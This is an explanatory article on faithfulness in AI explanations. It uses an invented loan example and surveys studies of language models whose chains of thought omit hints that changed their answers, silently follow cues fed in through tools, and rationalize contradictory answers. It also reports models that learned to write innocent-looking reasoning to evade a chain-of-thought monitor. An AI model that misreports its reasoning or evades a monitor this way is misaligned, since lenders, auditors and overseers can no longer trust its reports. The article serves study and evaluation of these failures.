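# Designing and evaluating explainable AI when a system's explanations may not reflect its reasoning

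## Kinds of AI explanation and what makes one unfaithful

Explainable AI is a branch of AI research that tries to give people a usable account of why an automated system produced a particular output. Lenders, hospitals and courts want such accounts so that they can check decisions and answer to the people affected. For a long time, the accounts came mostly from separate tools that researchers built to probe a system from outside. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce such accounts themselves. They generate text by predicting it one fragment at a time, and they generate reasons as readily as answers, so a user who asks why a model recommended something gets a fluent, orderly paragraph within seconds.

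That procedure does not guarantee that the paragraph describes what led to the recommendation. Researchers call the match between an explanation and what led to the output faithfulness, but they disagree about how to measure it and, to a surprising extent, about what the word means.

### One application, four explanations

A bakery asks a lender for $60,000 to buy a second oven. It earns $44,000 a year after costs, and with the new loan it would owe $40,000 a year in debt payments, so its earnings cover its payments 1.1 times. The lender's guideline asks for at least 1.25. The file also shows one late payment, six years of trading and a postal code. A language model reads the file, recommends declining the loan, and gives a reason: "Earnings cover debt payments only 1.1 times, below the guideline of 1.25." (The bakery, the lender and every figure attached to them, here and below, are inventions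 for illustration.)

Most people would call that sentence an explanation. What kind of explanation it is depends on where it came from.

Suppose the model first output "decline" and the loan officer then asked why. The sentence the model writes in reply is a self-explanation, which is a model's written account of its own answer. The model wrote this sentence after making the recommendation, so the sentence cannot have contributed to the recommendation.

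Or suppose the model worked out the ratio in writing, compared it with the guideline and noted the late payment before it output "decline". This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. A language model takes in everything it has written so far each time it produces the next fragment, so a ratio it wrote down earlier can affect the final answer. But it may not, because the file alone may have been enough to settle the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

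A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each part of the input, computed by a separate method such as LIME or SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour on inputs close to the case being explained, then uses the simple model's weights as the scores. For the bakery, the scores towards "decline" might be 0.40 for the earnings ratio, 0.35 for the postal code and 0.05 for the late payment. These scores don't give the loan officer an argument, but they include the postal code, which the written reason left out.

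Finally, a credit manager who never saw the model's output could put the same sentence in a letter to the bakery to show that the refusal follows the lender's guideline. The sentence would then be a justification. Miller, in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), says that a justification gives reasons why a decision is good and does not necessarily aim to describe how anyone reached it. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), report two questions for telling them apart: an explanation answers how the system arrived at the prediction, and a justification answers why we should believe the prediction is correct. Henin and Le Métayer, whose view *Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises, go further. They hold that explanations and justifications differ in kind, that the legitimacy of an automated decision depends on whether someone can justify and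 contest it, and that an explanation alone is not enough for this.

So a sentence about an earnings ratio can be both a good justification and a false self-explanation. The baker who wants to know whether the refusal follows the rules needs the justification, but the same sentence may mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model treats postal codes as a reason to refuse.

Researchers also confuse these distinctions. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought by the claims they made for it. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or the safety argument depended on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

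### Faithful, plausible, correct

Three properties of an explanation are easy to run together. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing a reader finds it. Correctness concerns its content: whether the statements are true and really do support the recommendation. (Whether the recommendation itself is right is a separate matter again, since a lender can refuse the right loan for a bad reason.)

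The bakery's case shows how much the three can differ. In each row below, the model recommends "decline", and the second column gives the real cause, which we can stipulate because the case is invented.

| Reason the model writes | What produced "decline" | Faithful | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Earnings cover payments only 1.1 times, below the guideline of 1.25." | The postal code | No | Yes | Yes |
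| "Only $4,000 is left after payments, so earnings cover payments 0.1 times." | That calculation, which wrongly subtracts the payments before dividing by them | Yes | Yes, to a hurried reader | No |
| "The application arrived on a Friday." | The day of the week | Yes | No | No |
| "Two in three bakeries close within a year." (False) | The postal code | No | Yes | No |
| "DSCR 1.10x, sub-threshold." | The postal code | No | Not to the baker | Yes |

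The last row gives the same reason as the first, but in a credit analyst's shorthand. It would convince the analyst but not the baker. Because readers differ in this way, *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators account for a reader's expertise when they measure plausibility.

The explanation in the top row should worry a lender most, because it is a sound argument that played no part in the decision. A loan officer who checks the ratio and the guideline will find both correct and sign off. Only a second application with the same accounts and a different postal code would expose the problem. The arithmetic mistake in the second row looks more serious but is much easier to deal with, because anyone who redoes the sum will find it. Since that explanation is faithful, the mistake they find is also what caused the refusal.

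### A matter of degree

The standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers often failed to specify which of the two they were evaluating. In one of their examples, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to show how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge's belief in it has legal consequences.

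Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of an explanation can only measure its plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Suppose a tool highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept the model's good answers more often and its bad ones less often. The tool improves their decisions even though its highlights do not reflect how the model works.

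They also argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the process behind an output, so it loses information and will diverge from that process for some inputs. A determined critic can therefore find a counterexample for practically any method. Jacovi and Goldberg thought the field was doing this to one method after another without making progress. They wanted a scale, so that people could establish when a method is faithful enough to be useful. The scale could rate faithfulness by model and task, or by region of the input. For example, the bakery's lender might find that the written reasons track the recommendations closely for established shops but badly for firms under two years old, and could then use the reasons only for established shops.

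This seems right to us as a practical matter, but they left the scale for others to construct, and that work is unfinished. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measurement relies on a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

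### Does a faithful explanation have to contain good reasoning?

The phrase "true reasoning process" leaves open what, exactly, an explanation has to get right. In the first version of their paper, from 2025, Barez and colleagues proposed three criteria for a chain of thought:

- It must be procedurally sound, meaning that it follows the accepted standards of reasoning for the subject, such as logic or the law.
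- Its steps must be causally relevant. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step is irrelevant. Change "one late payment" to "no late payments" in the bakery's chain of thought, and if the model still declines, the late payment had no business being there.
- It must be complete, in that it discloses all the relevant causes of the conclusion. They do not read this as a demand for a line of text for every internal operation.

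They considered all three necessary. In their view, an explanation was faithful only if it was both procedurally correct and accurate about the model's decision process.

Soundness differs from the other criteria because it requires good reasoning as well as accurate reporting. By this criterion, the arithmetic error in the bakery example makes the explanation unfaithful, even though the text records exactly what the model did. Other authors leave soundness out. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that we should be able to interpret a model's incorrect predictions just as we do its correct ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues state that a wrong prediction can have a faithful explanation.

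The 2026 revision moves some way towards them. Barez and colleagues now describe a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction, roughly a simplified causal model that keeps the important parts of the computation and how they affect one another. They say that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason badly. But the same passage calls all the criteria jointly necessary, so the text is still inconsistent. The narrower definition, which doesn't require soundness, is more useful for someone building a loan system. If a faithfulness score falls whenever the model reasons badly, the lender can't use it to decide whether to repair the model or the explanation.

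The revision also separates out a fourth criterion, causal dependence, which requires the conclusion to depend on the written reasoning and not on something else. In its example, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm. The correct answer is 30 cm, but if the question includes a false hint that the sides sum to 32, the model may copy the 32 into its last step and answer "32 cm" without mentioning the hint. A reader would then wrongly think the answer came from the geometry rather than the hint.

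Zaman and Srivastava (2025) dispute the completeness requirement in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to Barez and colleagues. They argue that a model's computation runs across many components at once, so any linear account of it must compress and select. An omission may therefore show only that the explanation is incomplete. Suppose the earnings ratio and the postal code both pushed the model towards refusing the bakery, but the written reason mentions only the ratio. Barez and colleagues would call that reason unfaithful if the postal code was a critical cause, whereas Zaman and Srivastava would not treat the omission by itself as proof of unfaithfulness. Both sides agree on the facts of such a case, and an auditor looking for discrimination will want to know about the postal code whether the explanation is called unfaithful or incomplete.

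### Whether a model can report on itself at all

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) raises the more basic objection that language models cannot explain their answers. A model produces an answer by predicting text, and it produces an explanation by running again and predicting more text to satisfy a request for reasons. A real account of how the answer arose would refer to the training data, the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the numbers it computed while handling the input). If the model cannot draw on that information when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it.

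According to Sarkar, asking for the answer and the reasons in a single prompt may well change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the reasons still have no grounding in the mechanism that produced it. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation", because it stands outside the output it is supposed to explain, and contrasts it with LIME and SHAP, which derive their scores from the model's behaviour. An exoplanation can still help a user weigh up an answer, but Sarkar advises putting a disclaimer in front of it.

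Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat the argument and add the practical difficulty that asking for an explanation may influence the decision. If the bakery asks for a written reason, it may receive a different recommendation than it would have otherwise.

Sarkar's argument depends heavily on the "if" in its premise. Whether a model has any usable access to its own workings is an empirical question, and the fact that the same process produces its explanations and answers does not settle it. A model without such access could still give a faithful explanation. The credit manager who knows the lender's guideline could correctly guess why the model refused the bakery, and on Jacovi and Goldberg's definition a correct account is faithful however its writer arrived at it. But if the model lacked access, the lender would have no special reason to believe its account over the manager's. The argument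 also applies less well to a chain of thought than to a self-explanation written afterwards, because a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help to produce it.

Introspection is a stricter standard than faithfulness, and researchers also disagree on how to define it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal by Comsa and Shanahan, who count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Song and colleagues object that this is too generous, because a model could meet it by reading its own transcripts and drawing conclusions that any outsider could draw.

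Researchers disagree about Sarkar's conclusion. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, including stronger ones. They take this as a sign of self-knowledge. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two well-known kinds of introspection experiment and concluded that the models could have succeeded without privileged access to their internal states, by using cues in the input or noticing that something was unusual. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the results on privileged access mixed.

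## How stated reasons come apart from behaviour

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are reliable by adding something to the input that should not matter, seeing whether the answer changes, and then checking whether the stated reasons mention the addition. They can do this without settling whether the model has access to its own workings.

### Influences that go unmentioned

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early version of this experiment in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They gave the models multiple-choice questions preceded by a few worked examples, and reordered the options in those examples so that the correct choice always had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues recount, the models then often picked that letter, and their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it,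 and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The 36% is the largest drop in accuracy, not the share of explanations that were unfaithful.

Later experiments also used other hints. Zaman and Srivastava list the main types: the same answer letter repeated in the worked examples, a visual mark next to one option, an answer left in the metadata (machine-readable labels that accompany a text), and someone's opinion, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". A loan file can easily contain equivalents, such as a field reading "expected outcome: decline" or a note that the branch manager expects a refusal.

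Zaman and Srivastava check whether a model used the hint by first asking the question without it. They then randomly pick an option the model did not choose, add a hint pointing to it, and ask again. They count only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option. Another language model judges whether the hint appears in the chain of thought in those cases. In their main test, the tested model always outputs its most probable next fragment of text, so random variation between runs cannot explain the switch.

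The mention rate therefore covers only the cases where the hint changed the decision. Suppose the lender adds the branch manager's note to 1,000 files that the model would otherwise approve (these figures are invented). The model now declines 120 of them and cites the note in its reasons for 30, so the mention rate is 30 out of 120, or 25%. The other 90 applicants receive refusals that don't mention the note, even though it changed the decision.

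Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so roughly 25% of the time. The rate for DeepSeek R1 was about 39%. Both are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In another 2025 study, Chua and Evans found that R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek V3, which lacks that training. Barez and colleagues report both studies. Reasoning training seems to help, but the gap between 39% and 59% for R1 suggests that a single mention rate should not be treated as a fixed property of a model.

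A model can also make up steps to fit the hint. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", and it wrote a multi-step derivation that ended at 4. When they traced the model's internal computation, they found that it had worked backwards from the 4 to produce an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead there. A loan officer could face the same problem if the model took "decline" from the manager's note and then looked for a ratio to support it.

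### Cues that arrive through a tool

In most of these experiments, the hint was in the user's message. A working loan system is more likely to fetch the accounts, emails and officer's notes through tools, which are software functions that the model calls and that return text. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it makes a difference if the hint arrives through a tool instead. They used 15 models whose parameters anyone can download, most of them from 2026.

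Gema and colleagues asked questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also included a cue about the user's leanings. This cue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer the leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. They kept only the cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. They then checked whether the chain of thought included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue.

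All 15 models were less likely to state their decision to follow the user's leaning when the cue came through a tool rather than the user's message, and also when they had to infer the leaning. The drop from user message to tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Pooled across the models, 43% to 58% of answers followed the user's leaning in each of the four conditions.

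OLMo's huge gap overstates the danger, because that model seldom followed cues from a tool in the first place. For this reason Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a model follows the cue without saying so:

silent adoption = rate of following the cue × (1 − rate of stating the decision)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the loan officer's notes show she distrusts food businesses, and that the model follows her leaning in 50 files out of 100 and says so in 20 of those 50. Silent adoption is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, so 30 files in 100 carry her bias with no record of it. On every model, silent adoption was higher for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

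Asking models for better reporting did not reliably help. Instructing them to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because the models silently adopted cues in the user's message more often. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

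The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. A language model did the judging, and a second judge found stated decisions more often for every model, though it reproduced the main pattern. The researchers also wrote the tool calls instead of letting the models choose them. Still, a lender that puts test hints only in the prompt will probably get an overly favourable result for a system that reads its files through tools.

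### The same answer to opposite questions

Planted hints are artificial, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested whether the problem also occurs without them. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, in the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and collected ten answers to each question. A model contradicts itself if it answers yes to both or no to both.

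Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one of the clearer examples. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, the model answered no in 198 of 200 runs. Its published reasoning cited India's location in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no in 126 of 200 runs. The published reasoning this time was that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but the second rejects the kind of comparison that the first relies on.

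Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or towards no across the whole group of similar questions, and the errors went in the direction of that lean. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, so the lowest rates are hard to distinguish from zero.

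Longer reasoning did not always make explanations more faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of unfaithful explanations rose slightly when its thinking allowance was increased from 1,024 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) to 64,000. The model often declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller allowance, but with the larger one it kept reasoning and made up reasons for a yes or a no.

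The models may not have leaned toward an answer before constructing their arguments. Changing the order of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and reasoning faithfully from different facts could lead to different answers. In the typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts cited, which fits this explanation. But another 18% used the same facts and changed the argument, which differences in recall cannot explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of a leaning in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

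### Wrong steps on the way to right answers

The same researchers gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for university students, and examined only the solutions that ended in the right answer. They looked for what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts, where the argument depends on a plainly invalid step that the text presents as sound.

One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Only n = 1 works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one combination for n = 2, which failed, then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its answer contains no such examination. When Arcuschin and colleagues showed the step to the same model in a separate conversation, it classed the step as invalid, so it could recognise the error. For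 all three developers, reasoning models took fewer such shortcuts than their ordinary counterparts. The samples were small, and the researchers treat their rates as a lower bound.

The lender's equivalent would be a credit summary stating that the bakery's cash flow was reviewed for the whole year, when the text discusses only March. An officer who agrees with the conclusion could easily miss the discrepancy.

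The evidence is much weaker for a related failure, silent correction, in which a model writes a wrong step and then continues with the right value without acknowledging the error. Barez and colleagues give the example of a triangle whose longest side is first calculated as 16 and later given as 13. They cite Arcuschin and colleagues among those who documented the pattern, but Arcuschin and colleagues list it among their negative results. They searched five models' correct answers to mathematics and science questions and flagged between none and about 2% of them, depending on the model and the test. They concluded that the models had probably seen the problems in training and remembered the answers. In one flagged case, GPT-4o wrote "y = 2 × y" and then used y = 2 × 70, which may just be a slip in notation. A model that remembers an answer can get it right despite faulty working, but it can't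 do this with a new loan application because it has no answer to remember.

### A method the model did not use

When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. When asked how it got that answer, it describes the method children learn at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues compared this account with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features inside a model contribute to which others. They found features that worked like a lookup table. One responded to adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which gives the answer's approximate size. Other features performed calculations, and the answer came from combining both kinds. Barez and colleagues, who report the case, note that the model's account omitted the lookup features.

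This self-explanation was correct and plausible, since the school method does give 95, as anyone can check. The bakery example is similar, because the earnings ratio was a sound reason but the postal code was behind the decision. Textbooks and web pages often describe the carrying method, so a model could learn to recite it without drawing on its own computation, as we would expect from Sarkar's argument. The experiment tested one model on simple sums, so it shows that an explanation can differ from the computation, but not how often this happens.

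### Where the gap comes from

One proposed cause is that models compute in parallel but write in sequence. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model given 24 ÷ 3 may recall the answer, recognise the eight times table and carry out the division all at once, while a sentence can describe only one of these routes. Because the routes are redundant, the model can still answer 12 when researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought about the square root of 144. Most of the direct evidence for parallel routes comes from smaller models, and Barez and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis about large ones.

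Training is another reason a model's explanations may not reflect its reasoning. A reasoning model typically learns by writing a chain of thought and an answer. A program checks the answer, and training makes successful outputs more likely. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this procedure does not guarantee that the chain is correct. Developers who do train the chain may have goals other than accuracy. DeepSeek, for example, gave R1 extra training partly to stop its chains from mixing English and Chinese, which made them easier to read. Pavel Izmailov, a New York University researcher who also works for Anthropic, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that he doubts this kind of training gives models any incentive to write faithful chains.

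Rewarding a model for chains of thought that look good can make them less faithful. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write innocent-looking chains while continuing the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch. Training on people's ratings might also teach a model to give explanations that please people instead of accurate ones, but it cannot be the only cause of unfaithfulness. In the opposite-questions experiment, a Llama model without such training had a higher unfaithfulness rate (3.25%) than a related model with it (2.09%).

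*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a chain of thought to notes written by someone who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and forgets everything they have done every ten seconds. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. They would write down the results they need for the next interval, perhaps in abbreviations only they understand, and leave out much of the thinking that produced those results. Someone else who looked at the board afterwards could easily misread it.

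A language model is in much the same position, since only the text carries over from one pass to the next. Levy and colleagues write this as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text after k passes, M is one run of the model, and ⊕ means "append". In computing, the stored information that a process needs in order to continue is called its state. On this view, the chain of thought is state, and its job is to make the next pass possible. It does not have to describe the previous one.

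They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which a formula produces each number from those before it. A program that calculates 42 this way first writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. It needs those numbers to get to 42, but the list doesn't explain the calculation because it leaves out the formula. The program could also add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten when it reads the number back. It would work just as well, but anyone who took the written numbers at face value would be wrong.

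This explains how a chain of thought can improve an answer without explaining it. But the thought experiment shows only that the text and the computation can differ, and experiments like those above are needed to measure how much they do. Levy and colleagues state without qualification that the reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, which is a stronger claim than the results support, because most pairs of questions passed.

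Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to stop calling these tokens thoughts. Their best-known target is the "aha" in R1's chains, which DeepSeek's researchers presented as a moment of insight. A person who says "aha" has usually just changed their mind. The model has no lasting internal state that could change in this way, and its next pass differs only in that the input contains one more token. Quanta Magazine describes experiments from Kambhampati's laboratory in which replacing correct chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not reduce performance on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares the chains to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the particular words hardly matter.

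Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees in the same article, saying the company's model reasons as a human would. The researchers the magazine interviewed accept that negative results, especially from small models, may not apply to the newest products. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may need its written steps to solve hard problems, in which case the steps help cause the answer. Outsiders can't easily check this for the leading commercial models because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains. A lender who buys one of these systems may be reading a summary of the chain, which could introduce further errors.

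People also give reasons that leave out the real cause of their choices. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality and did not mention its position, much as the explanations from Turpin's models did not mention the position of the answers. Barez and colleagues argue that this does not excuse models, because we can check a human expert's account against documents and other evidence, and people do not normally undergo training that separates what they say from what they think. Researchers can also inspect a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

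### Does leaving out a hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the hint test on three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where a model switched its answer, its chain of thought did not mention the hint. They nevertheless dispute the inference that these chains played no part in the answers.

Their main evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. A hint can act on the answer directly, or it can change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. To tell these apart, they combine inputs and chains that do not belong together. Here is the method applied to the bakery and the branch manager's note, with invented probabilities:

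| File the model reads | Chain of thought it is given | Probability of "decline" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Written without the note | 0.30 |
| With the note | Written without the note | 0.40 |
| Without the note | Written with the note present | 0.55 |

The direct effect of the note is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. The indirect effect, which passes through the chain, is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25. The note can have this indirect effect even if the chain never mentions the manager. The chain might include a long discussion of the late payment and leave out the six years of trading, and that emphasis alone could move the model towards a refusal.

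Zaman and Srivastava analysed chains of thought that did not mention the professor's opinion. The indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, and in some cases it was larger than the direct effect. When the hint was an answer in the metadata instead, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits the older suspicion that the model takes the answer first and writes the reasons afterwards.

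Many of these chains also scored as more faithful on other measures. One measure replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains that had failed the hint test passed this one, and in one setting up to 60% did. Another measure makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. By that measure, at least half of the chains it could assess from one Llama model contained a step that mattered.

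Zaman and Srivastava's argument from repeated sampling is less convincing. They had each model answer the same question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For Google's small Gemma model and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 chains. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness, since the model does mention the hint if it gets enough attempts. But a low mention rate can also produce a high figure. If, hypothetically, 10 chains in 100 mentioned a hint, a random draw of 16 from those 100 would include at least one of them about 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the curve stayed nearly flat for the other two hint types on the small models, which they think random lapses would not produce, but a mention rate close to zero would also give a nearly flat curve. Even if they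 are right, the baker receives only one explanation, which may be incomplete.

Their automated judge was also poor at recognising mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. They therefore repeated the two alternative measures on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

Together, these results are good evidence that a model's failure to mention a hint does not prove that its written reasoning had no effect on the answer. A narrower version of the original finding still holds. Models regularly leave out influences that changed their answers, and a reader of the chain of thought cannot tell when this has happened. Zaman and Srivastava's result may even make an auditor's work harder. If the postal code affects the bakery's application by changing which facts the model emphasises,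 every written step can be true and can contribute to the refusal without the postal code ever being mentioned. A high mention rate does not show that the explanations are complete either because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model that reports the planted hints may still omit other causes that nobody thought to plant.

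## Deciding what an explanation must establish, and for whom

An explanation can leave out part of what shaped an answer and still be good enough for some readers. Which omissions matter depends on what a reader takes the explanation to mean. The first design step is therefore to write that meaning down as a claim specific enough for a test to prove false. "The system explains its recommendations" is too vague to test.

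Take the sentence the model wrote about the bakery: "Earnings cover debt payments only 1.1 times, below the guideline of 1.25." Readers could take it to claim any of the following:

- The ratio is 1.1 and the guideline is 1.25.
- The lender's rules support a refusal on these figures.
- The ratio led the model to recommend a refusal.
- The model would have recommended approval at a ratio of 1.25.
- The bakery will get the loan if it reaches 1.25 and applies again.

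A loan officer can check the figures against the file and the rules against the guideline, but someone has to study the model to find out whether the ratio led to the recommendation. A developer can test the claim about a ratio of 1.25 directly by entering earnings of $50,000 in the file, which is 1.25 times the $40,000 the bakery would owe in payments each year, and running the model again. The claim about a future application also depends on the lender, which may change its model or its guideline before the baker comes back. If the lender doesn't want to make that promise, it must not word its letter as one.

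Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model can predict defaults accurately from something that doesn't cause them, such as a postal code. A faithful answer to the first question would then mention the postal code, but the applicant would not become a safer borrower by moving.

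### Five readers and what each one needs

Martens and colleagues list five purposes for explanations: winning acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, exposing faulty reasoning, improving the model and helping people learn. They also note that readers' interests partly conflict. Detail that helps a developer can overwhelm an applicant, and an explanation simple enough for the applicant may not satisfy a regulator.

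Readers' acceptance is a poor design goal, because they can accept a convincing false reason as easily as a true one. It is safer to start from the decision each reader has to make. In the table, "checkable support" means facts and arguments the reader can verify without trusting the model. "Predictive value", which researchers call simulatability, means the explanation helps the reader predict the system's answers to similar files.

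| Reader and decision | Faithfulness | Checkable support | Predictive value | Usable next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer: accept the recommendation or override it | Needed for anything she can't check herself | Essential | Helpful for spotting files the model handles badly | What to verify in the file |
| Applicant: contest the refusal or apply again | Essential | Essential for the facts about her | Essential for any change the letter suggests | Essential |
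| Developer: find and repair a fault | Essential, above all when the answer is wrong | Helpful | Essential | Which input or component to test |
| Auditor: look for discrimination | Essential, with no relevant cause left out | Not enough | Essential, for each group of applicants | Not needed |
| Learner: become a better credit analyst | Needed only for learning about the model | Essential | Needed only for learning about the model | Helpful |

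The loan officer has to judge the loan, and she can do that from the accounts. An explanation that points her to figures she can find in the file helps her even if the model arrived at "decline" through the postal code. She also needs the evidence on the other side, such as the six years of trading, because a true but one-sided argument can lead her to refuse a sound business. And she has to be able to check the support in the time she has. If an explanation cites forty pages of bank statements and she has five minutes per file, she can only take it on trust.

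The baker can't run the model or look at other people's applications. If the late payment on her record is a mistake and the model refused her because of it, a letter citing the earnings ratio will lead her to dispute the wrong thing. Any change the letter suggests must also be faithful to the model, or she may spend a year raising her earnings to $50,000 and be refused again.

A short, concrete suggestion can be more useful to a rejected loan applicant than a long list of causes. In an example from Martens and colleagues, an applicant receives a list of the 100 most important features, although an extra $200 of income alone would have changed the outcome. But suggestions also make it easy to tell only part of the truth. In another of their examples, a bank truthfully tells a woman that it would have approved her with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan, but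 withholds that the model would have approved her if she were a man.

Developers need to know what the model did, including when it did something stupid. But they can tolerate a few misleading explanations more easily than the baker can, because they can change the input, run the model again and discard an explanation that doesn't hold up, though this takes time.

A letter that gives only lawful reasons is almost worthless to the auditor as evidence, because a discriminatory system could produce the same letter as a fair one. An explanation that cites the postal code as a factor gives the auditor a lead to investigate, but the auditor still has to compare the system's decisions across groups of applicants.

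A trainee credit analyst learning from a model's explanations mainly needs their content to be correct. Similarly, Claude's explanation that it added by carrying the one would serve a child learning arithmetic well, even though Claude added differently. If the trainee's job were to supervise the model, she would need its explanations to reflect how it reached its outputs.

### Judging an explanation by the action it supports

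Herrewijnen and colleagues want evaluators to judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how much the explanations help people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. They propose this partly because existing faithfulness tests have weaknesses. Many of these tests alter an input and observe the output, but the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may ignore the altered text and answer from what it learned in training.

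They suggest that a model could put feature attribution scores into plain words for people who can't interpret them. It could also set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. Or several models could present arguments for different views and people could decide. At the lender, the second approach would mean that the model stops recommending "decline" and instead lists the ratio and the late payment as arguments against the loan and the six years of trading as an argument for it.

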